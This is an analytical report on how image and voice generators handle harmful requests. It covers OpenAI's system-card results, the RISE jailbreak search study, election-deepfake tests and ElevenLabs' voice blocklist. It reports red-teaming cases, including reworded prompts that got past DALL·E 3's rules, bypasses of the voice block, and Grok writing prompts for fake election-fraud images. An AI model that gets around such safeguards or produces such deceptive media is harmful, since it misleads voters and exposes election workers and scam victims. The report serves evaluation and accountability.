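Unlike the 2025 addendum, the system card for Images 2.0 gives no figure for over-refusal. A service that blocked every request would have scored 100% on the card's main measure. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published numbers whether the newer checks are better at both blocking harmful requests and allowing harmless ones, or are just stricter.

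### Images 2.5, category by category

In September 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. The company again tested with prompts designed to produce images that violate its policies, and this time it published the results by policy area. Each prompt led to a safe image, a block, or a violating image that reached the user.

| Policy area | Safe image (Sunburst) | Blocked (Sunburst) | Violating image shown: Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
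|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
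| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

The new versions look safer than Images 2.0 in most areas, but no difference in violating images shown was statistically significant, overall or in any area. The counts are small. The political percentages are consistent with a set of 282 prompts and one violating image from Sunburst, two from Flare and three from Images 2.0. The drop in extremism from 2.56% to zero could be a single image out of 39. OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that the results apply only to this fixed set of prompts.

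OpenAI put fake or compromising pictures of real people in the "Other" row, together with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to get around the safeguards and requests based on images. That row has a fairly high rate of violating images, but readers can't tell whether pictures of real people did better or worse than the rest. A separate rate for pictures of real people would best show whether the harm rules work, since OpenAI replaced its ban on public figures with those rules.

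The system's checks blocked almost nine in ten sexual prompts but only about one in ten political prompts, because the grader considered nine in ten of the images from political prompts acceptable. The model may have left out whatever would have made those images harmful, or the policy may allow most political pictures. Outsiders use other standards, and in October 2026 NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new generator made images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

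A rate near 1% can still mean many images. People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). As an illustration, if one request in 1,000 resembled the test prompts, Sunburst's overall rate would mean about 33,000 violating images a week.

### From matching a taxonomy to judging outcomes

In both 2026 system cards, OpenAI says it has moved from evaluating images with "a raw taxonomy-matching approach" to one based on the real risk of harmful outputs. For Images 2.5, it adds that it studied how harms occur in its products.

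OpenAI gives no examples, but the distinction is fairly clear. Matching a taxonomy means checking whether an image belongs to a listed category, for instance because it contains a weapon, blood or a swastika. Judging outcomes means considering whether giving the user the image would probably cause harm. A swastika in a history lesson does little harm, even though it matches the category of hate symbols. An image of a candidate in a hospital bed could mislead voters the day before an election without matching any category.

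OpenAI had already rewritten its text policy on illicit behavior in a similar way. The new approach should generalize better to harms that nobody has listed, and it should reduce refusals of harmless pictures that look alarming. In explaining the 2025 policy, Jang similarly said that OpenAI wanted better methods for recognizing harmful uses of swastikas instead of a ban on them.

Rules based on harm are harder to grade than rules based on content. Two graders who agree that a picture contains a swastika may disagree about whether it promotes anything. Scores also depend on how the evaluation is done. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that 0.87% of test prompts led Images 2.0 to produce a violating image that both checks missed. In September, it reported 1.64% for Images 2.0 as the baseline for the new models. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed in between. The difference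 between these two figures is larger than the difference between Images 2.0 and Sunburst in the September test.

### What happened under a stricter judge

*RISE*, a study by the AI security company White Circle (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), shows how much depends on the judge. It used an automated search to look for prompts that got past the safeguards of commercial image generators. The researchers withheld the prompts and the strategies behind them, but their measurements are useful.

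Earlier researchers had reported high success rates for attacks on DALL·E 3, in one case above 85%, but most had relied on automated detectors to decide whether an attack had worked. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared several of these detectors with labels from people, and found that they missed explicit images and flagged images that were not explicit. NudeNet, which also supplied the counts in the tests of erasing nudity, found only 8% of the DALL·E 3 images that people had labeled as explicit, and a third of the images it flagged were not explicit. Another detector found 79% of the explicit images, but about two thirds of its flags were wrong.

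The researchers then wrote strict criteria for each type of harm and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model. When checking DALL·E 3 images for nudity, it found 70% of the explicit ones, and 67% of its flags were correct. That was much better than the older detectors but still not accurate enough to rely on alone, so people made the final decisions for the main results.

Under this stricter judging, most of the earlier successes disappeared. One method had a published success rate of about 31% against DALL·E 3. When Kharlapenko and colleagues reran it, NudeNet counted a success for 17 of 33 prompts, but the stricter judge found only 3 violating images in 990 attempts. Three other methods worked almost every time on older open models and never on DALL·E 3. The researchers had to reconstruct some methods without the original code or data, so they may have underestimated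 those methods. Still, the published figures made DALL·E 3's checks look far weaker than they were.

The new search did find real violations. For nudity, people confirmed that at least one of three attempts produced an explicit image for 13.3% of prompts on DALL·E 3, 9.5% on Google's Nano Banana 2 and 3.3% on GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's 2026 model for developers and the newest of the three. The often quoted 13% therefore applies to a system from 2023. Because each prompt had three attempts, the rates per image were lower.

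The researchers also tested four other types of harm. For most, they estimated the success rate by multiplying the automated judge's rate by the share of its flags that people confirmed in a sample.

| Type of harm | Agreement between people (κ) | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.46 to 0.57 | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| Self-injury | 0.38 | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% |
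| Graphic violence | 0.37 | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% |
| Suicide | 0.34 | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% |
| Hate | 0.24 | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% |

GPT-Image-2 seems much better protected against nudity than against hate or violence. But the effort spent on each search varied, and the rates for hate and violence depend on labels that people often disagreed about.

### When people disagree about harm

The second column of the table gives *Fleiss' kappa* (κ), which measures how much a group of people agree beyond what chance would produce:

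κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The reviewers labeled each image as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation. If two reviewers would give the same label half the time by chance, the kappa of 0.57 for nudity means that they agree on about 79% of images, and the kappa of 0.24 for hate means that they agree on 62%.

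Part of this disagreement comes from the study's design. The reviewers were members of the research team who labeled the images without detailed instructions or examples, and the images were unusually difficult because they came from attempts to get past safeguards. People would agree far more often on ordinary traffic, where most pictures are plainly harmless. More instructions would probably also increase agreement.

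But some of it reflects real differences in interpretation. Kharlapenko and colleagues mention pictures of a red liquid that looks like blood, among objects that suggest something innocent. Whether one violates a policy on violence depends on the policy and the person reading it. Judgments about nudity depend less on such context, which is one reason the researchers used nudity for their main comparisons.

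This limits what a harm-based rule can achieve, or at least what anyone can show it achieves. Under the assumption above, if a classifier always agreed with one reviewer, a second reviewer would still find it wrong on 38% of the hate images. Training a larger classifier would not help, because no set of answers would satisfy both reviewers.

Disagreement also makes it harder to tell missed violations from over-refusals. If the service blocks the picture with the red liquid, one reviewer will count an over-refusal, and if it shows the picture, another will count a violation. This may partly explain why over-refusal in 4o image generation was highest for violent, abusive and hateful content, where the correct answer is least clear. A company that sets a stricter or looser threshold for such pictures is choosing whose judgment to follow.

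OpenAI grades each image ten times, which makes the verdicts more consistent, but ten judgments by one AI model may agree with each other and still differ from what most people would think. Publishing how often people agreed with the grader in each policy area would help outsiders interpret the results. OpenAI's models differed by one or two political images out of a few hundred, so even a small rate of disagreement between people and the grader could change the ranking.

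The company could also write more precise criteria, which would let it apply its policy consistently. People who disagree about whether a cartoon is hateful will probably also disagree about the definition of a hateful cartoon, but they can at least read the definition and challenge it. By contrast, people can usually agree on whether a realistic picture shows a particular senator, even if they disagree about whether the picture is harmful.

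## Election images: what outside testers found from 2024 to 2026

Several outside groups have tested image generators on fake election pictures, using their own definitions of harm instead of the policies AI companies grade themselves against. Election pictures are useful for comparing the two designs because some fakes show a candidate, whom a rule that refuses by name could protect, while others show only ballots, documents or unknown people.

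### Forty prompts on four generators

In February 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, tested Midjourney, Stability AI's DreamStudio, Microsoft's Image Creator, and DALL·E 3 in the paid version of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election. Twenty described Donald Trump or Joe Biden in a compromising situation, such as sitting in a jail cell or lying in a hospital bed. The other 20 described scenes that could support claims of fraud or voter intimidation, such as ballots in a dumpster or armed men outside a polling place.

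Each of the 160 test runs had two rounds. The researchers first entered the original prompt, then made five attempts with reworded versions, for example by describing a candidate instead of naming him. A run counted as a failure if either round produced an image that matched the request, looked realistic to at least two of the three reviewers and seemed misleading to at least two.

By that standard, 41% of all runs failed, as did 59% of the runs about voting. The center's report, published that March, gives no overall figure for candidates, but its percentages for each tool imply the following counts.

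| Tool | Published ban on politicians or public figures | Misleading candidate images (of 20) | Misleading voting images (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | Yes | 0 | 11 |
| Image Creator | No | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney | No | 13 | 13 |
| DreamStudio | No | 6 | 8 |
| All four | | 19 of 80 (24%) | 47 of 80 (59%) |

### Did protecting candidates leave voting scenes exposed?

The published policies don't fit well with the conclusion that companies protected famous names and neglected everything else. Image Creator blocked every candidate image, though its published policy listed no ban on politicians, so Microsoft may have enforced a rule it had not published.

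The gap between misleading images of candidates and misleading images about voting appeared almost entirely in ChatGPT and Image Creator, the two tools that blocked candidates. Together they produced no misleading images of candidates but 26 about voting in 40 runs. Midjourney and DreamStudio together produced 19 misleading images of candidates and 21 about voting.

However, the failure rates on voting scenes, 65% for the first pair and 53% for the second, are close enough that chance could explain the difference. Blocking candidates doesn't seem to have made voting scenes easier or harder to produce.

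The block did help the candidates. If ChatGPT and Image Creator had failed on candidates as often as Midjourney, the overall failure rate would have been 58% instead of 41%. The block also worked when the researchers described the candidates without naming them. Yang and colleagues got matching faces from DALL·E 3 for about half of their descriptions of politicians, but they counted any match, whereas this test counted only convincing fake photographs.

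ChatGPT also had some protection against voting scenes. In the first round it drew only two pictures, neither of them realistic, so all 11 of its failures came from reworded prompts. OpenAI's written rules listed "ballot-boxes" and "protests" alongside politicians as forbidden content. Rewording got around the rules on these subjects more often than the rules on people, likely because DALL·E 3's output classifier could still detect a famous face, while OpenAI described no such classifier for ballots.

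The scores also depend on how well each tool draws. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, but its failure rate was only 35% because many of its pictures contained visible errors. A better model with the same rules would have had a higher failure rate. The researchers included no harmless requests for comparison, so they did not measure over-refusal. One of their voting prompts asked for hundreds of people waiting in line to vote, an ordinary sight on election day.

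### A name rule that appeared before the election

A single test can also miss changes in a company's rules. Greene and colleagues, whose weekly tests showed OpenAI removing politicians' names from prompts, also sent the same 400 prompts each week to Stability AI and StarryAI. Over 18 weeks, StarryAI blocked none of the 7,200 requests it received. Stability AI blocked almost none until about two weeks before the 2024 election, when its weekly block rate jumped to roughly 64%. The rate stayed higher until two weeks after the election.

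Stability AI announced no clear change of policy, but the pattern looks like a temporary rule about names. During the jump, the service blocked 96% of prompts about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of prompts about other politicians. It was also more consistent than OpenAI over the whole study. When Stability AI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked a reworded version 96% of the time, compared with 25% for OpenAI.

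Such consistent blocking also stopped harmless requests. Greene and colleagues had made their prompts from news headlines, and some described only a rally or a dinner speech. A service that blocks almost every prompt about a presidential candidate in the last weeks of a campaign also blocks people who want to illustrate the news.

Midjourney also changed its rules. It had failed on 13 of the 20 candidate prompts in February, but by August it was blocking all requests for images of Biden and Trump, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims. NewsGuard mentions the August check in its report on a later test, *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025).

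In the same month, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing images with few restrictions. Michigan Public's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024) described pictures of people apparently stuffing ballot drop boxes and of Trump and Kamala Harris holding firearms. The images still had garbled text and unnatural lighting. When NewsGuard tried 20 prompts based on false news stories, Grok produced usable images for 16, Midjourney for 9 and DALL·E for 2.

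Kayser-Bril, in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, reported that in tests before the 2024 European Parliament elections, two of the largest providers did not follow safeguards they had recently announced.

### Fifteen public figures at a protest

By October 2025, OpenAI had dropped its ban on images of public figures. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six image and video generators to show 15 politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at the scene of a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes how five of the generators responded.

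| Generator | Which of the 15 people it depicted |
|---|---|
| Grok | All, though its picture of Zohran Mamdani was inaccurate |
| Meta AI | All except Taylor Swift, with the same problem for Mamdani |
| ChatGPT (4o image generation) | About half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every New York mayoral candidate |
| Gemini | Very few until an update that month, then Biden, Trump, Elon Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo, among others |
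| Sora | Only people who had made their likeness available |

Within each row, only the person changed, so any difference points to a rule about people or a gap in the model's knowledge. The Tow Center counted the pictures in which the person appeared but did not judge whether they would mislead anyone. Attending a protest is legal and often admirable, but a fake picture of a candidate at one could still damage that candidate.

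Oddly, ChatGPT's image generator still refused to depict about half of these people seven months after the ban ended. Some may have joined the opt-out list, or the model may have been more careful with political scenes. OpenAI told CJR only that Sora was stricter than ChatGPT because very realistic video and audio raise more serious concerns about likeness and deception.

New candidates can be protected by accident. Mamdani had become famous only recently, and when Grok and Meta AI generated images of him, they got his face wrong. A newer model, or one that accepts photos, would remove that protection even if the rules stayed the same.

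### Thirty false claims and no refusals

NewsGuard instead tests whether a generator will illustrate a claim that NewsGuard's analysts have already shown to be false. In late 2025, Chomnalez and Rubinson ran this test on Nano Banana Pro, Google's newly released image generator. They chose 30 false claims that had spread online in October and November, five each about health, US politics, European politics, the Middle East, major brands, and stories from Russian influence operations. They turned each claim into a short prompt and entered it once.

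Nano Banana Pro produced a convincing image for all 30. Google's general policy forbids using its AI to support misleading claims about democratic processes in order to deceive. But the generator drew unauthorized people going through a ballot drop box in Arizona as supposed proof of fraud in a city council election.

Only nine of the 30 prompts involved public figures, so even a perfect block on their names would not have stopped the other 21, including the one about the drop box. This result is better evidence for the limits of name rules than the 2024 test, because NewsGuard took its claims from actual rumors instead of inventing scenes.

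Chomnalez and Rubinson also found that the generator sometimes added real people whom the prompts did not name. It put a real news anchor in a fake MSNBC broadcast. For a false story about the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, it invented a social media account with the chief executive's name on it. Checking prompts for names cannot catch either case.

A zero refusal rate could mean that Google had no relevant safeguard, or that its safeguard did not recognize these claims as false. Many of the requests look harmless to someone who doesn't know the facts. A picture of a news presenter announcing a new tariff policy, for instance, is misleading only if no such announcement was made. A company could use a fact-checking database to screen prompts for false claims that are already circulating, but a new claim would get through until someone had checked it.

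### The Brennan Center's spring tests and October rerun

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, focused on false claims about how elections work. Its study ran from February to August 2026, and it repeated the image tests in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes both rounds.

The center first tested text. Its staff posed as people who sympathized with election conspiracy theories and asked six chatbots about rigged voting machines, mass voter fraud and similar claims. Every chatbot rejected every theory, even under repeated questioning. But half of their answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, as the study's co-author Lawrence Norden discussed with Hendrix (2026) in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

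The staff then asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused because the result would be disinformation. Grok wrote the prompts, with a warning that some of the images could cause civil unrest and a note that its rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. This is a clear example of how a harm-based rule can fail, because Grok could identify the harm but xAI had not put it on the list.

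With those prompts, all six image generators tested produced fake election material, including images of a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a raid on a voter registration drive, and an official-looking federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Norden told Hendrix that every tool made at least "a decent number" of deceptive items, which is too vague to compare with NewsGuard's rate.

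The companies' text safeguards had therefore not carried over to images. A chatbot would explain why mail ballots are secure, while an image generator, in some cases from the same company, would produce a photograph that seemed to show they were not. Rejecting a false claim is easier than recognizing that a picture of a mailbox will be used as evidence for one. But most of the chatbots did recognize this when the staff asked for the 100 prompts, so models were already capable of making that judgment.

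Several generators gave partial refusals. When asked for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, a tool from the video and image company Runway drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. Another company's generator put the ballots back on request. Ahmed concluded that an outright refusal is sometimes better. OpenAI's safe completions have the same weakness in images, because an almost complete fake photograph can be finished with one edit, while a paragraph without the dangerous details is hard to turn back into instructions.

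The center reran its image prompts in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) found real safety improvements at only one of the six companies.

| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally produced realistic fakes; the faster version removed a "fictional" label that the slower one had insisted on | Consistently drew cartoons; the slower version refused the fake memo outright |
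| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its images | More realistic images with no visible watermark, though an invisible one remained |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |

The other generators changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Meta's change is weak evidence of a new policy because it involves one prompt, and earlier tests showed that a generator may refuse a request one week and accept it the next. OpenAI's change is stronger evidence because ChatGPT responded the same way to many prompts.

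Norden's experience also suggests that this kind of harm is unusually easy to foresee. He told Hendrix that the details of election rumors vary, but the same themes return at every election: mail ballots can't be trusted, workers are stuffing ballot boxes, new ballots are appearing after the polls close. A company could write these themes into a harm policy once and keep using it, whereas it would have to rewrite a list of candidates for each election. All 435 seats in the US House of Representatives were up for election in 2026, so a list of just the two major parties' nominees could have needed about 870 names, most of them little known outside their districts.

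Fake pictures can harm people even when they show no one famous. Norden pointed out that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of false stories about their work. A fake photograph of an anonymous worker marking ballots casts suspicion on everyone who does that job in the place where it supposedly happened.

### How 80% and less than 1% can both be right

In the same month as the Brennan Center's rerun, NewsGuard asked OpenAI's new image generator for pictures that used false claims to disparage midterm candidates, and got them about 80% of the time. OpenAI had just reported that the better version of ChatGPT Images 2.5 gave users an image that violated its rules for 0.35% of the political prompts in OpenAI's own test.

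NewsGuard's earlier tests used 20 and 30 prompts. If this test was about the same size, the true rate for such requests could be anywhere from under 60% to over 90%. Even so, sampling error could not explain a gap this large. The two organizations asked for different pictures and counted different things as failures.

NewsGuard focused on requests for false and damaging pictures of candidates, while OpenAI's political prompts covered its political policies more broadly. Some of NewsGuard's requests might instead belong in OpenAI's "Other" category, which includes fake pictures of real people, but the rate there was also below 2%.

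The definitions of failure matter more. NewsGuard counts a picture as a failure if it supports a false claim, while OpenAI counts it as one if it violates OpenAI's policy. Suppose a service receives 100 requests for a false picture of a candidate, refuses 20, draws 30 as obvious cartoons and draws 50 as realistic photographs. A tester who counts every picture of the false claim will report a failure rate of 80%, and one who counts only pictures that could pass as photographs will report 50%. A company that permits criticism of politicians and forbids only pictures that mislead people about how to vote could report 0%.

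OpenAI's own numbers are consistent with a disagreement of that size. Users would have received an image for about 91% of the political prompts, so an outside judge with a stricter definition could in principle have put the failure rate as high as 91%. Many of the images were probably harmless substitutes, so the rate under NewsGuard's definition would be lower, but OpenAI's percentages do not show by how much.

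OpenAI and NewsGuard could settle this most simply by grading the same pictures. Until they do, neither figure can replace the other. OpenAI's figure measures how well the company enforces its policy, while NewsGuard's measures how easily a user can get a picture that the policy may or may not forbid. Realistic fakes of a candidate seem to break the likeness rule in OpenAI's current usage policies. If OpenAI's grader accepts them, the problem is how the company applies the policy, not how the policy is written.

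Other companies define election harm differently. According to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Anthropic prohibits both election-related abuse and misinformation more broadly, while Google points to its search and advertising policies on deception and manipulated media. An advertising rule applies when someone tries to spread a picture, after the generator has made it.

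The October results also suggest that ChatGPT's weakness has shifted from voting scenes to pictures of candidates. In 2024, it blocked every candidate image but failed to block 11 of 20 voting scenes. In October 2026, it answered the Brennan Center's prompts about election fraud with cartoons, but gave NewsGuard false pictures of candidates in about four out of five cases. The comparison is rough because the testers used different standards. Still, the shift is what one would expect from a company that had replaced a rule about public figures with rules about harm, and had come to see fake evidence of fraud as harmful and most pictures of politicians as legitimate speech.

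NewsGuard's own figures for OpenAI show a similar pattern, rising from 10% with DALL·E to about 80% with the new generator. The earlier test covered news in general, while the later one covered only candidates, whom DALL·E's ban protected, so the change of subject must account for some of the increase. Still, the old ban would probably have stopped many of the later requests, at least those for candidates famous enough for its filters to recognize.

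### Satire, and pictures that lose their context

Protecting political speech is the best reason to accept that drawback. Politicians have power over other people, and mocking them is a normal part of an election. A ban on their likeness blocks both a joke about a governor's policies and a forged photograph of the governor taking a bribe. Joanne Jang made a version of this argument when OpenAI dropped its ban.

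Politicians use the technology themselves. In October 2025, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York released an advertisement that showed him driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. According to CJR, anyone who spends time online could tell it was artificial, and his opponent, Mamdani, replied that a fake Cuomo might be better than the real one. In the same week, Trump posted a video mocking Democratic leaders, and California governor Gavin Newsom posted videos of a cartoonish JD Vance. A blocklist would have stopped Cuomo's staff from using an ordinary image service to depict their own candidate. It would most affect people without a campaign's money, who have fewer alternatives when ChatGPT refuses.

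Past elections offer some support for this view. Tuquero (2024), in *'Not the AI election'*, argued that AI had not defined the 2024 campaign, despite widespread fears and new laws in 16 states. CJR likewise reported that deepfakes had not played a large role. These are judgments about the whole election, and a fake picture could still matter in a close local race that few journalists cover. Fake pictures have also become much more realistic since then.

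The main objection is that a picture can spread without whatever made it a joke. The Center for Countering Digital Hate traced an AI image of Trump at a cookout to a parody account with nearly 143,000 followers. Only the account's profile said it was a parody, and people who saw the picture elsewhere would not have read that. On X, users had attached a fact-check to one post of the picture, but other posts without one received up to 369,500 views. The person who made the picture may not have meant to deceive anyone, so even a perfect judgment of the user's purpose might not have prevented this.

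A label on an AI-generated video helps only while it stays attached. In March 2026, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm released a video in which a computer-generated James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Texas, recited his own old social media posts. Talarico never filmed the video, which carried the words "AI-generated", according to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*. He had written the posts, so a check on the text would have found little that was false. The video was misleading because it showed him saying them proudly to a camera. Anyone who shortened or cropped the clip could have removed the label.

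Invisible labels are harder to remove than visible ones, but they only help if someone checks for them. A California law that took effect in August 2026 requires companies to put these labels in AI images. Ahmed (2026) found in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots do not check for them. In the Brennan Center's tests, chatbots often accepted fake pictures as real, including pictures they had made themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a photograph is real may therefore be wrongly told that it is.

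Anika Collier Navaroli, a Columbia journalism professor who has worked in content moderation, told CJR that even an open and harmless use like Cuomo's gradually makes people accept a practice that will do serious damage in malicious hands. If she is right, judging each picture separately will miss the part of the harm that comes from many individually acceptable pictures. But the same argument would justify banning much satire because of what other people might do later.

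ChatGPT's use of cartoons is a possible compromise, because it limits how realistic a picture is instead of what or whom it shows. A user can still accuse election workers of fraud with a cartoon of ballots in a dumpster, or suggest that a candidate is too old with a cartoon of the candidate in a hospital bed, but neither picture can pass as a photograph of a real event. The company can apply this rule without keeping a list of names or knowing which rumors are true. The rule prevents some legitimate uses, such as a realistic picture of a damaged ballot box for training poll workers, and a user may be able to make the cartoon realistic with another company's tool.

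## Voice: ElevenLabs' list of voices that may not be cloned

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, automated phone calls in a voice like Joe Biden's urged voters to save their votes for November. Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, concluded that the voice was almost certainly made with software from ElevenLabs, a startup that clones voices from short recordings. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible, as Murphy, Metz and Bergen reported in *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account* (2024). The political consultant who admitted to planning the calls received a $6 million fine, and the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated robocalls, according to NBC Miami.

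At the time, ElevenLabs allowed clones of politicians' voices if listeners could clearly tell they were hearing a parody. After the robocall, it added a blocklist called "no-go voices".

Either kind of rule could have stopped this call. Biden was an obvious choice for a list, and a filter can recognize a script that discourages people from voting. A fraud in which the caller imitates the victim's grandchild is much harder for either rule to stop.

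### From presidential candidates to celebrities

ElevenLabs first announced that it would block clones of candidates in presidential and prime ministerial elections, starting with the United States and the United Kingdom. By the weeks before the US election that November, the list had grown to hundreds of candidates, elected officials, other political figures and celebrities, according to ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections*. The company had also banned using its tools for political campaigning or for any imitation of candidates or elected officials. The ban on imitation had no stated exception for parody, so a joke in Biden's voice that was acceptable in January was apparently a violation by the fall.

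According to ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections*, the 2026 version of the list covers public officials, political candidates, celebrities and "other widely recognized figures". The company keeps adding voices in response to current events, user reports and new elections.

ElevenLabs' help page *What are No-Go Voices?* includes the question of why the company doesn't add more voices, but the company replies only that it is evaluating some. One possible technical reason is that a longer list blocks more people by mistake.

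### How a service recognizes a voice

A user who wants to clone a voice uploads a recording and can give it any name, so a list of names would be useless. The service has to recognize the voice itself. ElevenLabs calls its method proprietary, but speaker recognition usually works much like the face matching that a service can use to block pictures of public figures. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, tested typical systems on recordings of 1,168 professional Japanese voice actors. The main steps are:

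1. Software converts the recording to a standard format, removes silences and cuts the rest into pieces a few seconds long.
2. A neural network turns the speech into an embedding, a list of numbers like those used for faces, which depends mainly on who is speaking rather than on the words.
3. The system compares this embedding with a stored one for each listed person, often an average of several recordings.
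4. If the highest similarity reaches a chosen threshold, the service refuses to make the clone.

Suppose the threshold is 0.45. The service blocks a recording that scores 0.71 against Biden's stored embedding, as intended, but it also blocks a customer whose own voice scores 0.47 against a senator's.

As with faces, such false alarms become more common as the list grows. Let f be the chance that an unlisted person's recording wrongly matches any one listed voice, and N the number of listed voices. The recording passes one comparison with probability 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, it passes all of them with probability (1 − f)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one false match is

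1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With f = 0.0001 and N = 500, the probability is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. About one in 20 customers with an unlisted voice would be unable to clone it, although the system makes only one mistake in 10,000 comparisons.

| False matches per comparison | 10 listed voices | 500 listed voices | 5,000 listed voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 39% |
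| 45 in 10,000 | 4.4% | 90% | Nearly 100% |

The last row uses an error rate from a real product, the Turkish voice-cloning system described in *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner et al., 2026). The system checks whether two recordings come from the same person, and it wrongly accepts 0.45% of pairs from different people. That is good enough to compare a recording with one claimed speaker, but the same threshold would make a list of 500 voices unusable.

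A company can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more of the people on its list. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1% with 500 voices, f must be about 1 in 50,000. Kato found that with about 495 enrolled actors and false alarms held to 1%, three systems correctly identified only 12%, 28% and 47% of the recordings of enrolled people.

Voice actors are unusually hard to recognize because each performs many characters. Kato cites a test in which the error rate was 2.6% when actors kept to one style and 25.1% when they changed styles. A politician giving speeches should be much easier to recognize.

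Kato's results also show that the comparisons are not independent. With general-purpose software trained on English speech and about 1,100 enrolled actors, a real recording of someone who was not enrolled matched 3.9 actors on average. If those matches had been independent, about 98% of the recordings would have matched at least one actor, but only 48.9% did. Evidently some people sound like many of the actors and others sound like none. The formula therefore exaggerates how many customers a long list would block. But the customers the list does block would probably fail every time, since they can't easily change their voices.

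A system trained on Japanese voice actors did much better, matching only 17.5% of the same recordings to someone on the list. Both figures come from a fairly permissive threshold. A company that mostly wanted to avoid false alarms could lower them with a stricter threshold, but it would miss more listed voices.

### Tests of the list in 2024

404 Media's reporters soon got around the first version of the block and cloned Biden's voice, according to *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed*. They could also clone Taylor Swift's voice, which the list as first announced did not cover because she was not a candidate.

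*Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), a larger test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, followed in May. Researchers used six popular tools to try to clone the voices of eight politicians, each making five false statements, including a confession of election fraud and a warning not to vote. The tools produced convincing fakes in 193 of 240 attempts.

| Tool | Main safeguard found | Convincing | Blocked | Unconvincing |
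|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | List of voices | 14 | 25 | 1 |
| Veed | Speaker must read a set statement | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| Descript | Speaker must read a set statement | 34 | 0 | 6 |
| Invideo AI | Speaker must read a set statement | 38 | 0 | 2 |
| PlayHT | None that worked | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Speechify | None that worked | 40 | 0 | 0 |

ElevenLabs blocked all 25 attempts with the five American and British politicians on its list. It blocked none of the 15 with Emmanuel Macron, Ursula von der Leyen and Thierry Breton, whom the company had not added yet. The statements were the same for everyone, so only the speaker's identity made a difference. ElevenLabs responded that it blocked public figures at high risk of misuse and had further work to do, as Huo reported in *It’s quick and easy to clone famous politicians’ voices, despite safeguards* (2024).

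The only script filter the researchers mention did worse. Invideo AI blocked a statement about bomb threats at polling stations for promoting fear and possible misinformation, but only for two of the eight voices, and a second attempt got through. Invideo AI could also write its own scripts. From a short prompt about bomb threats, it produced a minute-long speech in Biden's voice urging people to stay away from the polls. A check on the prompt alone would have missed most of that speech.

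These results describe the tools as they were in 2024. Newer tests focus more on people who will never be on a list of public figures.

### A plea for money in a familiar voice

In a *grandparent scam*, a caller pretends to be a family member in an emergency and asks for money. The scam is older than voice cloning, but Pindrop's chief product officer told Axios that its pace and believability had fundamentally changed (*AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025). Research at Queen Mary University of London found that the average listener can no longer tell cloned voices from real ones, according to Biometric Update's *Voice clones can sound as real as human voices, says new research*.

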